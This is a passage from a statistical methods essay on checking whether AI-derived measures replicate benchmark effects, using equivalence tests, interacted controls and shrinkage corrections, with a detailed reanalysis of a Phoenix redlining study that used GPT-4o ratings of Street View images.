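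The proof takes a few lines. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. Let r₀ and r₁ be a neighbourhood's residuals in its benchmark row and its AI row. For any two numbers,

r₀² + r₁² = ½(r₁ − r₀)² + ½(r₁ + r₀)².

Since α, δT and γX are the same in both rows, they cancel from the difference:

r₁ − r₀ = gap − η − θT.

They do not cancel from the sum, where Y₀ and Y₁ are the benchmark and AI values:

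r₁ + r₀ = (Y₀ + Y₁) − (2α + η) − (2δ + θ)T − 2γX.

For any values of η and θ, α and δ can be adjusted so that 2α + η and 2δ + θ take the values that best fit the sums. The smallest possible total for the second part is therefore the same for every η and θ, so the least-squares estimates of η and θ minimise the first part alone. That is a regression of the gap on T, without X. Fixed effects cancel in the same way, because they are controls, one for each zip code.

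The standard error barely changes either. When it is clustered by neighbourhood, it depends on r₁ − r₀, so adding controls affects only the small-sample correction. A table in which θ stays the same as the researcher adds covariates and then fixed effects is not evidence of robustness, because the columns would match for any data. The result assumes that each control has the same value in both rows. A control that differs between the approaches, such as average AI-rated or survey-measured poverty in the surrounding neighbourhoods, does not cancel.

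To adjust θ, the researcher has to let the controls have a different coefficient under each approach. The fully interacted regression is

Y = α + δT + βX + μ_z + A × (η + θT + λX + ν_z) + error,

where μ_z is the fixed effect of zip code z under the benchmark and ν_z is how much it differs under the AI approach. This is the same as fitting one regression with controls to each series and subtracting the effects. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects* makes the general point that separate regressions fit inside a single one only if it includes every interaction, as *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) shows for experiments. The easiest way to get the adjusted θ is to regress the gap on T and all the controls.

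The six neighbourhoods show how much this can matter. Suppose the average age of the housing is 3, 4 and 5 decades in the treated neighbourhoods and 1, 2 and 3 decades in the others.

| Stacked regression | Benchmark effect | AI effect | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control for housing age | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Housing age with one shared coefficient | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Housing age interacted with the approach | 8 | 6 | −2 |

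With a shared coefficient, both effects shrink by 5 points and the difference stays at −4. In the last row, half of the difference disappears. The gap falls by 1 point for every extra decade of housing age, and treated neighbourhoods have housing that is two decades older on average, which accounts for 2 of the 4 points. (The numbers fit perfectly so that they can be checked by hand.)

A control changes θ only if it differs between the treated and untreated groups and is also related differently to the outcome under the two approaches. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) gives the corresponding conditions for a characteristic that stays constant over time. Both conditions are plausible for AI-derived indicators. Model ratings of photographs probably depend on housing age, street width or vegetation in ways that survey results do not, and policies rarely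 affect a random selection of neighbourhoods.

The adjusted value is relevant if the study will report an adjusted effect. A researcher who publishes a benchmark effect of 8 points and an AI effect of 6 should test the difference of 2, not a difference of 4 between effects the paper does not report. Readers can use the published tables to check that θ equals the difference between the separately estimated effects. If it does not, the controls probably lack interactions.

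The same omission is common in other fields. In *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates*, Caetano and Callaway (2024) found that economists often omit characteristics that do not change over time from difference-in-differences regressions because unit fixed effects absorb them. They point out that this can bias the estimate if the outcome's trend depends on those characteristics, for example if homicide rates develop differently in different regions. Rodrigues and Hatfield recommend interacting covariates with the time period, which in the stacked regression corresponds to interacting them with the approach.

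Simonsohn (2019), in *Interaction Effects Need Interaction Controls*, describes the problem for interaction terms in general. One of his examples is a study that found domestic violence rose by about 10 per cent when the local American football team lost unexpectedly. A possible alternative explanation was that more people watch games their team is expected to win. The researchers had controlled for the size of the television audience but not for its interaction with losing. When they added the interactions, the estimate fell only from 0.100 to 0.095, but its standard error rose from 0.031 to 0.056.

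*Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models* (Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi) replicated 205 estimates from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review*. In about 60 per cent of those papers, adding the omitted interactions changed most of the estimates by more than 100 per cent.

Interacted controls may raise the standard error of θ, which can make an equivalence test harder to pass even when θ itself does not change. With many controls and few neighbourhoods, the fully interacted regression may have too many coefficients to estimate. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) discusses a method that selects controls with the lasso, a technique for picking out the most useful predictors, and then estimates the effect by ordinary regression on the selected controls.

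### What separate standardisation removes

Many studies convert each series to standardised units before stacking. Subtracting each series' mean removes any constant difference in level and leaves θ unchanged, but η no longer measures how far the model overestimates or underestimates poverty in untreated neighbourhoods.

Dividing each series by its own standard deviation removes differences in scale, which can change θ completely. In the six neighbourhoods, the standard deviation is 8.2 points for the benchmark and 5.8 for the AI series, so the effects of 14 and 10 points both become 1.71 SD and θ is 0.00. Standardising hides the AI series' 4-point understatement of the effect because the series also understates the differences between neighbourhoods by almost the same proportion.

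With a single explanatory variable, the effect on a standardised outcome is the correlation between the variable and the outcome, divided by the variable's standard deviation. Comparing separately standardised effects therefore means comparing correlations, and the correlation between closure and poverty is 0.94 in both series. The comparison shows whether job-centre closures separate poorer from less poor neighbourhoods equally well in both series, but not how many people are affected.

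Separate standardisation can also create a difference when the effects in percentage points are equal. Suppose both approaches give an effect of 8 percentage points, but random errors raise the standard deviation of the AI series from 10.5 to 13 points. The standardised effects are then 0.76 and 0.62 SD, so θ is about −0.15 SD.

If both series are in the same units, it is better to divide both by the benchmark's standard deviation than to standardise each separately. This changes only the units. In the six neighbourhoods, the effects become 1.71 and 1.22 SD, and θ is −0.49 SD. When the AI model gives only a rating from 0 to 10, separate standardisation may be the only practical option, and the claim of agreement should then be limited to standardised effects.

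The usual standard error for θ treats the standard deviations as known, although they are estimates. This has little effect in large samples. In a bootstrap, the researcher can allow for it by standardising again within every draw. For a single regression, *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) proposes an equivalence test for standardised coefficients.

### Testing the difference or the ratio

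TOST can be applied directly to θ with a suitable standard error. For the six neighbourhoods, suppose the margin is 3 percentage points. The critical value from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom is 2.13, so the 90 per cent interval runs from −5.7 to −2.3. The interval extends below −3, so the test fails to show equivalence. Because the interval also excludes zero, the researcher can say that the effects differ.

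Pairing can also decide whether a good measure passes. Suppose the estimated effect in a larger city is 8 points on the benchmark and 7 on the AI measure, each with a standard error of 1, and the estimates have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference is 0.45, and the 90 per cent interval runs from −1.7 to −0.3, inside a margin of ±3 points. Ignoring the covariance would raise the standard error to 1.41 and widen the interval to between −3.3 and 1.3, so the measure would fail the test.

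If the margin is a share of the benchmark effect, such as 80 to 125 per cent, the researcher tests the ratio of the effects instead. With paired data and a positive benchmark effect, she can test the two limits with regressions on rescaled gaps:

- Regress AI − 0.8 × benchmark on T. The coefficient must be significantly above zero.
- Regress AI − 1.25 × benchmark on T. The coefficient must be significantly below zero.

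The standard errors account for the pairing because each neighbourhood contributes one number. Both regressions include controls as usual. After a stacked regression, the same tests apply to the combinations 0.2δ + θ and θ − 0.25δ.

In the six neighbourhoods, the first coefficient is 10 − 0.8 × 14 = −1.2, so the AI series fails the equivalence test. Repeating the calculation with other multipliers and keeping those the test does not reject gives a 90 per cent interval of 0.67 to 0.76 for the ratio of the AI effect to the benchmark effect.

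Testing the difference and testing the ratio can lead to different conclusions. In the larger city, the AI series passed the difference test with a margin of 3 points. The ratio is 0.875, but the series fails the ratio test because the 90 per cent interval, 0.78 to 0.97, extends just below 0.80. The ratio test is stricter here because it requires an AI effect of at least 6.4, which is 80 per cent of the benchmark effect, while the 3-point margin allows an effect as low as 5. The researcher should choose between the two tests when she sets the margin, before she sees either result.

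## The Phoenix redlining study, read again with an equivalence test

Howell and colleagues asked whether the parts of Phoenix that federal officials marked as bad investments in the 1930s are poorer and less green today. They estimated the effect twice, once with a census survey and a map of tree canopy, and once with GPT-4o's ratings of street photographs. Because the two estimates did not differ significantly, they concluded that GPT-4o replicates the benchmark. Their published tables include enough detail to run an equivalence test on the same numbers.

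### Redlining and the comparison groups

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a US federal agency, graded the residential areas of 239 cities from A ("Best") to D ("Hazardous") and coloured the D areas red on its maps. According to *Beyond redlining*, most people in the red areas were Black, immigrants or members of other minorities, and the Federal Housing Authority and mortgage banks systematically denied home loans and insurance to residents of C and D areas. The grading system influenced lending until 1974.

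Scholars disagree about how much of today's inequality the maps themselves caused. Climate and Community's *Lessons from the study of redlining and health for green housing investment* warns against putting too much causal weight on them, because people moved between the HOLC, other parts of government and private real estate, taking racist ideas about property values with them. Some economists compare homes on either side of a boundary to isolate the effect of the grades. *Estimating the causal effect of redlining on present-day air pollution* describes two such studies, one of which found lower home values and more Black residents on the D side of C-D borders.

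The Phoenix study uses a simpler comparison. Its units are census block groups, the smallest areas for which the Census Bureau publishes these survey estimates. Only 27 of them have grade D, and very few have any grade at all, so Howell and colleagues added ungraded areas to the two comparison groups:

- The "ideal" group contains the city's single grade-A block group and 149 affluent, ungraded ones in Gilbert, a suburb.
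- The "stable or declining" group contains 49 block groups with grade B or C and 919 ungraded ones elsewhere in Phoenix.

The total is 1,145 block groups. Howell and colleagues enlarged the comparison groups to gain precision, and one grade-A area would have been far too few. But the 27 redlined areas now limit the precision of the redlined–ideal comparison. If poverty varies equally in both groups, even an unlimited number of ideal areas would lower the standard error of the difference by only about 8 per cent.

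The main "effect" in this study is therefore the gap between redlined Phoenix and a prosperous suburb that the HOLC never graded. That gap provides little evidence of what redlining caused. This matters less for comparing measurement approaches, because the survey and GPT-4o are both used to measure the same gap. But the gap makes the task easy, since a model needs less skill to distinguish these places than to distinguish two sides of a street.

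### Three ways to measure poverty and trees

The benchmark for poverty is the American Community Survey, and the benchmark for tree canopy is a Google data set. The two automated methods work from 19,480 Google Street View images. (The summary table lists 26,285 panoramas and 1,159 block groups, so it probably describes a slightly larger sample.)

Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o four prompts. In the first two, it identified the type of housing and any signs of poor upkeep on the façades, signs of deprivation in the street, such as dirt lots, abandoned vehicles, potholes and window bars, and any trees. The last two prompts gave it back its own lists. It estimated the share of the visible scene under canopy from the list of trees, and the share of households below the federal poverty line from the housing type and the signs of neglect. For each estimate, it chose a band, such as 0.20 to 0.40,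 and then a number inside the band. The researchers averaged the answers for each block group.

The rival method is a ResNet, an older type of image-recognition network, which labels every pixel in a photograph as road, building, tree and so on. It estimates poverty and canopy from the share of pixels in each category.

For each of the three approaches Howell and colleagues fitted the same regression to the same block groups,

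Y = δ Redlined + βX + μ_z + ρWY + error,

where X is a set of census characteristics, μ_z is a fixed effect for the zip code, and WY is the spatial lag, a summary of the outcome in the adjoining block groups. They started with no controls, then added the census characteristics, and then either the fixed effects or the lag. The version with the lag is their preferred model. They standardised each outcome separately. A composite "sustainability index" combines the two outcomes, and its coefficients equal half the canopy coefficient minus half the poverty coefficient in every regression without the lag. The index is therefore not an independent third test.

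The design is strong because it uses the same units, controls and comparison groups for every approach, so a difference in effects can come only from how the outcome was measured. Each block group has all three values, so the comparison is paired. The ResNet provides a second model to compare with GPT-4o, which helps readers see whether the study could have detected a poor measure. Howell and colleagues also printed their prompts and standard errors, which readers need to check their conclusion.

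Across block groups, GPT-4o's poverty estimates account for 60 per cent of the variation in survey poverty, against 29 per cent for the ResNet's. For canopy, the figures are 40 and 16 per cent. Seven census characteristics, including the shares of Black, Hispanic and college-educated residents, account for 55 per cent of the variation in poverty on their own, and adding GPT-4o's photograph-based estimates raises this to 69 per cent.

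### The published conclusion

To compare the effects, Howell and colleagues stacked the three series and added an interaction term for each automated method, with the benchmark as the omitted category. They call the next step equivalence testing, but their null hypothesis is θ = 0, as in an ordinary test of no difference. They report that for GPT-4o this hypothesis "cannot be rejected" for any outcome or specification, "implying GPT-4o replicates the ACS/GEIE benchmark" (the survey and the Google canopy data). For the ResNet, they report a significant difference only for poverty.

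The inference from a non-significant difference to agreement is the mistake that Altman and Bland described. Here there is a further problem, because the differences are not all non-significant. These are the interaction terms that Howell and colleagues printed, in SD with standard errors in brackets:

| Outcome and model | Redlined × GPT-4o | Redlined × ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty, zip code effects | −0.11 (0.13) | −0.78 (0.13) |
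| Poverty, spatial lag | −0.11 (0.12) | −0.79 (0.12) |
| Canopy, zip code effects | 0.35 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.16) |
| Canopy, spatial lag | 0.36 (0.15) | 0.01 (0.15) |
| Index, zip code effects | 0.23 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.11) |
| Index, spatial lag | 0.24 (0.11) | 0.40 (0.11) |

GPT-4o's four terms for canopy and the index are all more than two standard errors from zero, and Howell and colleagues starred each as significant at the 5 per cent level. They also starred the ResNet's terms for the index, although their text describes that difference as non-significant.

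The text may be based on the bootstrap instead. Howell and colleagues resampled whole block groups in 500 draws, which preserves the pairing, but their figure shows a 95 per cent interval for each approach's own effect, not for θ. Overlap between such intervals does not reliably show whether two paired estimates differ. Each draw already gives a value of θ, so an interval for it would have needed no further resampling. Resampling single block groups also treats neighbouring areas as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

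### Which approach is the omitted category

Shared controls cancel from θ, so the interaction terms should match the unadjusted differences between the effects estimated in the separate regressions. This can be checked for the comparison with the ideal group, because those effects are in the supplementary tables.

| | Poverty | Canopy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark effect | 2.046 | −1.196 | −1.621 |
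| GPT-4o effect | 2.156 | −1.549 | −1.852 |
| ResNet effect | 1.378 | −1.545 | −1.462 |
| GPT-4o minus benchmark | 0.110 | −0.353 | −0.231 |
| Benchmark minus GPT-4o | −0.110 | 0.353 | 0.231 |
| ResNet minus benchmark | −0.668 | −0.349 | 0.159 |
| ResNet minus GPT-4o | −0.778 | 0.004 | 0.390 |
| Stacked regression, row labelled "GPT-4o" | −0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Stacked regression, row labelled "ResNet" | −0.78 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

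The row labelled "GPT-4o" equals the benchmark's effect minus GPT-4o's, and the row labelled "ResNet" equals the ResNet's effect minus GPT-4o's. All six numbers match to two decimals. None would match if the benchmark were the omitted category, as the published table indicates. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o was the omitted category and the rows have the wrong labels, but only the code could confirm this inference.

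Two other patterns support this reading. First, the terms hardly change between the zip code model and the spatial model, as happens when controls have no interactions with the approach. The spatial lag differs between approaches and so does not cancel exactly, which may explain the changes of 0.01. Second, with zip code effects, the average poverty effect across the three approaches is 0.81 SD in both the stacked regression and the three separate regressions. The two averages also match for canopy (−0.71) and the index (−0.76). The controls thus adjusted the average effect but not the differences between approaches.

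With corrected labels, GPT-4o overstates the redlining effect on all three outcomes instead of understating it. The relabelling changes neither the size of the difference between GPT-4o and the benchmark nor its standard error, so it does not affect the equivalence test below. It does change the interpretation of the ResNet results. The published zero for canopy now means that the ResNet agrees with GPT-4o, and both estimate a canopy gap about 0.35 SD larger than the benchmark's.

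### The equivalence test on the published estimates

These are the results for GPT-4o, using the standard errors from the zip code model and the corrected signs:

| Outcome | GPT-4o minus benchmark (SE) | p-value, test of no difference | 90% interval | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Canopy | −0.35 (0.16) | 0.03 | −0.61 to −0.09 | 0.61 |
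| Index | −0.23 (0.11) | 0.04 | −0.41 to −0.05 | 0.41 |

Poverty, canopy and the index all fail the equivalence test at the conventional margin of ±0.2 SD. For poverty, the p-value is 0.24. Even an estimated difference of exactly zero would have failed, because with a standard error of 0.13 the 90% confidence interval would extend to ±0.21. The study was therefore too imprecise to show agreement on poverty at this margin. For canopy and the index, the data point to a real difference.

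A margin of 0.32 SD for poverty is wide or narrow depending on the effect that a researcher wants to reproduce. The benchmark effect in the preferred spatial model is 0.35 SD, so an AI series could miss almost all of it, or nearly double it, and still fall within the margin. But the interaction term compares unadjusted effects, and the margin is only 16 per cent of the unadjusted benchmark effect of 2.05 SD.

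GPT-4o even passes the rule for generic drugs on this unadjusted poverty gap. Its effect of 2.16 SD is 105 per cent of the benchmark's. With the standard errors of the separate regressions and no allowance for pairing, the test statistics for the 80 and 125 per cent limits are 3.4 and −2.1, so both one-sided tests reject. GPT-4o fails the same rule on canopy, where its effect is 130 per cent of the benchmark's. There is thus fairly good evidence that GPT-4o finds the same standardised poverty gap between redlined Phoenix and its prosperous suburb, but that evidence comes from the size of the gap and the closeness of the estimates, and a non-significant difference would not have provided it.

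The standard errors may be wrong. For every outcome and model in the stacked regression, the two interaction terms have the same standard error to two decimals. Ordinary regression formulas give this result because they treat each row as a separate block group, but standard errors that allow for pairing would usually differ between GPT-4o and the ResNet. A rough correction can be made from the standard errors of the two separate effects and a guess at the correlation between them. GPT-4o's poverty estimates correlate with the survey at about 0.77 across all block groups and its canopy estimates at about 0.63, so 0.7 and 0.6 are reasonable guesses. The standard error for poverty then falls to about 0.09 and the smallest passing margin to 0.26. For canopy, the standard error falls to about 0.11 and the p-value of the test of no difference to about 0.002. Pairing therefore makes GPT-4o look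 better on poverty and worse on canopy. Correlation between neighbouring block groups would raise the standard errors again.

### The difference in the adjusted models

Most readers of the study will look at the adjusted effects, but the stacked regression does not test whether these differ between the automated method and the benchmark. Subtracting the benchmark estimate from the automated one in the separate regressions gives this difference. A positive difference for poverty, or a negative one for canopy, means that the automated method finds a larger redlining effect.

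| Difference from the benchmark effect (SD) | No controls | Census characteristics | Zip code effects | Spatial lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, poverty | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| ResNet, poverty | −0.67 | −0.56 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o, canopy | −0.35 | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| ResNet, canopy | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.31 | −0.28 |

The differences depend considerably on the controls. Adding census characteristics almost removes GPT-4o's disagreement on canopy, which suggests its canopy errors vary with features such as population density or the social make-up of an area. In the spatial model, GPT-4o's canopy effect is smaller than the benchmark's.

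The zip code column deserves little weight. All but one of the ideal block groups are in Gilbert, which shares no zip code with Phoenix, so a regression that compares areas within the same zip code estimates the redlined–ideal difference from the one ideal block group in Phoenix. Adding zip code effects raises the standard error of the benchmark poverty effect from 0.10 to 0.31.

In the preferred spatial model, the redlining effect on poverty is 0.35 SD with the survey, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.21 with the ResNet. GPT-4o's effect is almost twice the survey's, and the ResNet's is closer, although Howell and colleagues present GPT-4o as the better instrument. If the estimates were independent, the difference of 0.33 between GPT-4o and the survey would have a standard error of 0.12, a p-value of 0.006 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.53. The estimates are almost certainly positively correlated,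 so the true standard error is smaller and the evidence of a difference is stronger.

One complication is that the spatial models do not measure quite the same thing under each approach. In a model with a spatial lag, poverty in one block group feeds into its neighbours and back again. If the lag is an average over neighbours, the total effect of a change that reaches every area is

δ / (1 − ρ),

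where ρ is the strength of the feedback, and Howell and colleagues estimated a separate ρ for each approach. If ρ were 0.7 for the survey and 0.4 for GPT-4o, the total effects would be 1.17 and 1.14 SD, and the two approaches would agree. Those values of ρ are invented. A fair comparison needs the total effects with an interval for their difference, which means carrying both δ and ρ through the bootstrap.

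Neither approach clearly detects a canopy effect in the spatial model. The effect is −0.21 SD with the benchmark and −0.11 SD with GPT-4o. The supplementary table marks both as significant with stars, but the standard errors of 0.116 and 0.085 imply p-values of about 0.07 and 0.21.

### The other comparison group

Howell and colleagues expected a smaller effect when they compared redlined areas with the stable or declining group, which resembles them more closely than the ideal group does. They treated a smaller effect as a sign that the method works. For poverty, the published coefficient falls from 2.05 SD against the ideal group to 0.83 SD against the stable or declining group.

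These smaller coefficients are probably mislabelled and seem to compare the rest of Phoenix, not the redlined areas, with the ideal group. The poverty rate in redlined areas is 48.5 percentage points higher than in ideal areas and 27.8 points higher than in stable or declining ones. The second gap is 57 per cent of the first, but its coefficient of 0.83 is only 40 per cent of the first gap's 2.05. The coefficient better fits the 20.7-point gap between the stable or declining group and the ideal group, which is 43 per cent of the first gap. The same holds for the other five combinations of outcome and approach. The two comparisons with the 27 redlined areas should also be about equally imprecise, but the published standard error is 0.058 against the stable or declining group and 0.122 against the ideal one. In the table for the index, Howell and colleagues label most of the closely related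 rows "Surrounding Phoenix" instead of "Redlined".

If so, a reader can calculate the effect of redlining relative to the rest of Phoenix by subtracting one set of coefficients from the other.

| Redlined minus stable or declining areas (SD) | Benchmark | GPT-4o | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, no controls | 1.22 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| Poverty, census characteristics | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Poverty, spatial lag | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
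| Canopy, no controls | −0.89 | −1.02 | −1.26 |

This comparison is harder and more interesting than the one with Gilbert because both groups are in the same city. GPT-4o does well on it. Its poverty effects differ from the survey's by 0.02 SD or less until the spatial lag is added, and it clearly beats the ResNet except in the spatial model. The effect still falls as expected, from 2.05 to 1.22 with the survey. No standard errors are available for these derived effects, so their smallest passing margin can't be calculated.

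### Levels

Howell and colleagues standardised each series separately, so none of the effects above reflect how much poverty each approach finds. The group averages are very different.

| Average (%) | Ideal | Stable or declining | Redlined | Redlined minus ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, survey | 13.1 | 33.8 | 61.6 | 48.5 |
| Poverty, GPT-4o | 4.2 | 10.7 | 20.1 | 15.9 |
| Poverty, ResNet | 26.6 | 32.4 | 42.4 | 15.8 |
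| Canopy, Google data | 14.7 | 12.1 | 7.4 | −7.3 |
| Canopy, GPT-4o | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | −1.8 |
| Canopy, ResNet | 12.9 | 12.3 | 10.0 | −2.9 |

Every approach ranks the three groups in the same order. But redlined areas average 62 per cent poverty in the survey and 20 per cent in GPT-4o's estimates, and the gap between redlined and ideal areas is only a third as large in GPT-4o's estimates as in the survey. GPT-4o's gap of 16 percentage points is practically the same as the ResNet's. Its standardised effect is larger (2.16 against 1.38) only because its estimates vary less between block groups.

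Part of the gap in levels may come from different definitions of poverty. The survey's poverty rate averages 34 per cent across the Phoenix areas outside the redlined group, more than twice the city's official rate of around 14 per cent. The benchmark may therefore count households below some multiple of the poverty line, whereas GPT-4o was asked for the share below the line itself. The canopy measures also differ, since the benchmark measures tree cover over the land and GPT-4o estimated how much of a street scene the trees fill.

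A simple rescaling of GPT-4o's estimates does not make them match the survey. When Howell and colleagues regressed survey poverty on the estimates, the best-fitting line was 10.2 points plus 2.2 times the estimate. That line predicts 54 per cent poverty in redlined areas, where the survey figure is 62 per cent, and 19 per cent in ideal areas, where the survey figure is 13 per cent. The predicted difference between the two areas is 35 points, compared with 48.5 in the survey.

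Some uses depend on the levels. An agency that gave grants to block groups with more than 40 per cent poverty would miss nearly all the redlined areas if it relied on GPT-4o's estimates, because 40 per cent is five standard deviations above the average estimate for those areas. The standardised effect is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether redlined areas are relatively poor.

### The journal version and its data

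The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Urban Sustainability* under a new title. The journal version's code repository, AntJam-Howell's *MLLMs, Street View and Urban Policy-Intelligence*, lists its analyses and data. The three approaches and the main models are unchanged: regressions with zip code effects, spatial models and a bootstrap. Survey poverty now comes from the five-year estimates for 2018 to 2022, where the earlier tables gave 2023. The canopy series is now described as Tree Equity Score data, although it still carries the Google abbreviation. The repository does not list an equivalence test.

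The most relevant addition to the comparison is an analysis of the survey's margins of error by HOLC grade. If the survey's estimates are less precise in redlined areas, the benchmark is least reliable in the areas that matter most to the study. Suppose the standard error of a single redlined block group's poverty rate is 12 points. The average over 27 such block groups then has a standard error of about 2.3 points from sampling alone. That is small relative to a gap of 48.5 points, but not relative to the adjusted effect of 0.35 SD, which is about 8 points.

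The script is written in R, which uses the alphabetically first label as the omitted category unless the analyst chooses another. If the benchmark's label came after "GPT" in the alphabet, that would explain the swapped rows in the earlier table.

Anyone can check this with the replication data, which Arizona State University researchers deposited as *Multimodal LLM, Geospatial AI, and Urban Policy* (2025). The repository includes a file with all three series for every block group. A reader could regress the gap between GPT-4o's estimate and the survey estimate on redlining and all the controls, cluster the standard errors by district, and compare the 90 per cent interval with a margin fixed beforehand.

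The number of redlined areas would still limit the result. With a margin of 0.07 SD, or 20 per cent of the benchmark effect in the spatial model, the standard error of θ must be about 0.024 to give 80 per cent power when there is no true difference. If the two separately estimated effects correlate at 0.7, the standard error for Phoenix is about 0.067, which is precise enough only for a margin of about 0.20 SD, more than half of the benchmark effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.024 would take around 210 redlined block groups, nearly eight times as many as Phoenix has, so researchers would have to pool several of the 239 cities that the HOLC graded.

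## How errors in the AI measure distort an effect, and how to correct for them

In Phoenix, the poverty gap between redlined and ideal areas was a third as large in GPT-4o's estimates as in the survey, while the estimates overstated the gap in tree canopy after standardisation. An equivalence test can detect such differences, but it doesn't explain or remove them. A short equation for the AI model's errors shows where a difference in effects comes from. With benchmark values for a random subsample of places, a researcher can also estimate the difference there and subtract it from the AI-based effect.

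### Shrinkage and differential error

Write each neighbourhood's AI value as

Y_AI = a + bY + e,

where Y is the benchmark value. The constant a is an error that all neighbourhoods share. The slope b is the number of points by which the AI value rises when the benchmark rises by one point, and e is whatever error remains. If the explanatory variable has an effect δ on the benchmark and an effect γ on the remaining error, its effect on the AI value is bδ + γ. Subtracting δ gives the difference in effects:

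θ = (b − 1)δ + γ.

The term (b − 1)δ is shrinkage. When b is below 1, neighbourhoods differ less in the AI series than in the benchmark, and the effect shrinks in the same proportion. The term γ is differential error, which arises when the model's mistakes depend on the explanatory variable.

If b is 0.6 and the benchmark effect is 0.5 SD, with both series in units of the benchmark's standard deviation, shrinkage alone lowers the effect by (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20 SD, but the total distortion also depends on γ.

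| Differential error (γ) | Effect under the AI approach | θ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In the third row the two errors cancel, so with a large enough sample this AI series would pass any equivalence test. It still has both errors, however, and would probably fail with a different explanatory variable.

Shrinkage multiplies the true effect, δ, by b, so a single positive b cannot create an effect or reverse one. Differential error adds γ regardless of δ. If job-centre closures had no effect on poverty, a γ of 0.20 would still produce an AI-based effect of 0.20 SD.

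Where both series exist, a researcher can separate shrinkage from differential error by regressing the AI value on the benchmark value, with coefficient b, and the explanatory variable, with coefficient γ. In the city of eight neighbourhoods, b is 1 and γ is −4 points, so differential error explains the whole difference. In the city of six, b is 0.7 and γ is 0.2, so shrinkage takes 4.2 points off the effect of 14 and differential error adds 0.2. Sampling error in the benchmark makes the estimate of b too low in this regression and shifts the remainder into γ. It does not bias θ as long as the survey's errors are unrelated to the explanatory variable.

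### Why predictions shrink towards the average

A model trained to minimise squared error makes predictions that vary less than the true values. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, give the example of a satellite image that looks like a place with a wealth score of 80. If the training data contained one such place and thousands with scores around 70, the prediction with the smallest expected error would be nearer 70. The model therefore overestimates the wealth of poor places and underestimates that of rich ones.

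Less accurate predictions shrink more. If the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, as they should be after good training, the covariance between predictions and truth equals the variance of the predictions. The slope b is then that variance divided by the variance of the truth, which is R². With an R² of 0.6, an effect of 0.5 SD is therefore measured as 0.30 SD. A researcher who standardises each series separately would divide 0.30 by the predictions' smaller standard deviation, 0.77, and report 0.39, understating the loss by nearly half.

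In the satellite data, b is close to R². Pettersson and colleagues trained image models on household surveys from about 69,000 places in 30 African countries. In places held out of training, R² was between 0.74 and 0.76 and the average slope was 0.79. If a policy were randomly assigned and the remaining errors were unrelated to it, these maps would show about four fifths of its effect on wealth. A second set of models, trained with an extra penalty for errors in any fifth of the wealth distribution, had a lower R² of 0.67 to 0.70 but a slope of 0.99, so their maps would give a less biased estimate of the effect.

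The simplest correction needs no new survey. The team that makes the map regresses its predictions on the benchmark in held-out places to estimate the intercept a and slope b, then converts each prediction to (Y_AI − a)/b. Anyone can then use the corrected map to study any policy. In simulated trials, estimated effects rose by only 0.54 for every unit of true effect before the correction and by 1.01 after it. Regressing the benchmark on the predictions instead would produce values that are again shrunk toward the mean, as happened in Phoenix.

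Pettersson and colleagues prefer a more elaborate correction, which adds to each prediction a term based on how common similar predictions are, and they report slightly better results with it. But by their formula this term averages zero within each group, so on its own it cannot change a difference between group averages, and the linear version is easier to trust.

Economists often ignore shrinkage. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) surveyed papers in general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that measured an outcome by satellite or similar means. Half of them trained a predictor on one sample, applied it to another and compared the average predictions for treated and untreated units. When the outcome affects the image, as crop burning does, this method shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. For a trial in India that paid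 farmers not to burn their fields, Rambachan and colleagues estimate that it understates the effect by 47 per cent.

Shrinkage can reverse the sign of an average effect if b differs between groups. Suppose a programme raises wealth by 0.6 SD in half of the villages, where b is 0.2, and lowers it by 0.2 SD in the other half, where b is 0.9. The true average effect is 0.20 SD, but the estimate from the AI series is −0.03 SD.

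### When the errors follow the explanatory variable

A model that treats old housing as a sign of poverty overstates the effect of job centre closures on poverty if the neighbourhoods that lost their centres have older housing. An interacted control for housing age would remove this error, but only if the researcher thought to include it and had the data. The policy can also appear in the image directly, since a boarded-up job centre makes a street look poorer whatever its residents earn.

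In a cash-transfer trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 to eligible households in 328 randomly chosen villages, and 325 other villages served as the control group. Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning*, trained a model to outline every building in satellite images and classify its roof. Each transfer added 7.9 square metres of building and 13.6 square metres of tin roofing, and had no detectable effect on light at night.

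To convert these changes into money, they used surveyed control households to estimate how much building size rises with wealth, then divided the effect on building size by that slope. This is the same linear correction, with building size in place of the prediction. It gave a gain of $425 in household assets (95 per cent interval 61 to 788, in dollars adjusted for local prices), compared with $556 (485 to 626) in the household survey. The same calculation with tin roofs gave about twice the survey's figure.

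The roofs were misleading because only households under thatch could take part in the trial. Recipients apparently understood the money as meant for better roofs, and they owned more tin roofing than control households with the same wealth. Dividing by the slope makes such an error worse, since

(bδ + γ)/b = δ + γ/b.

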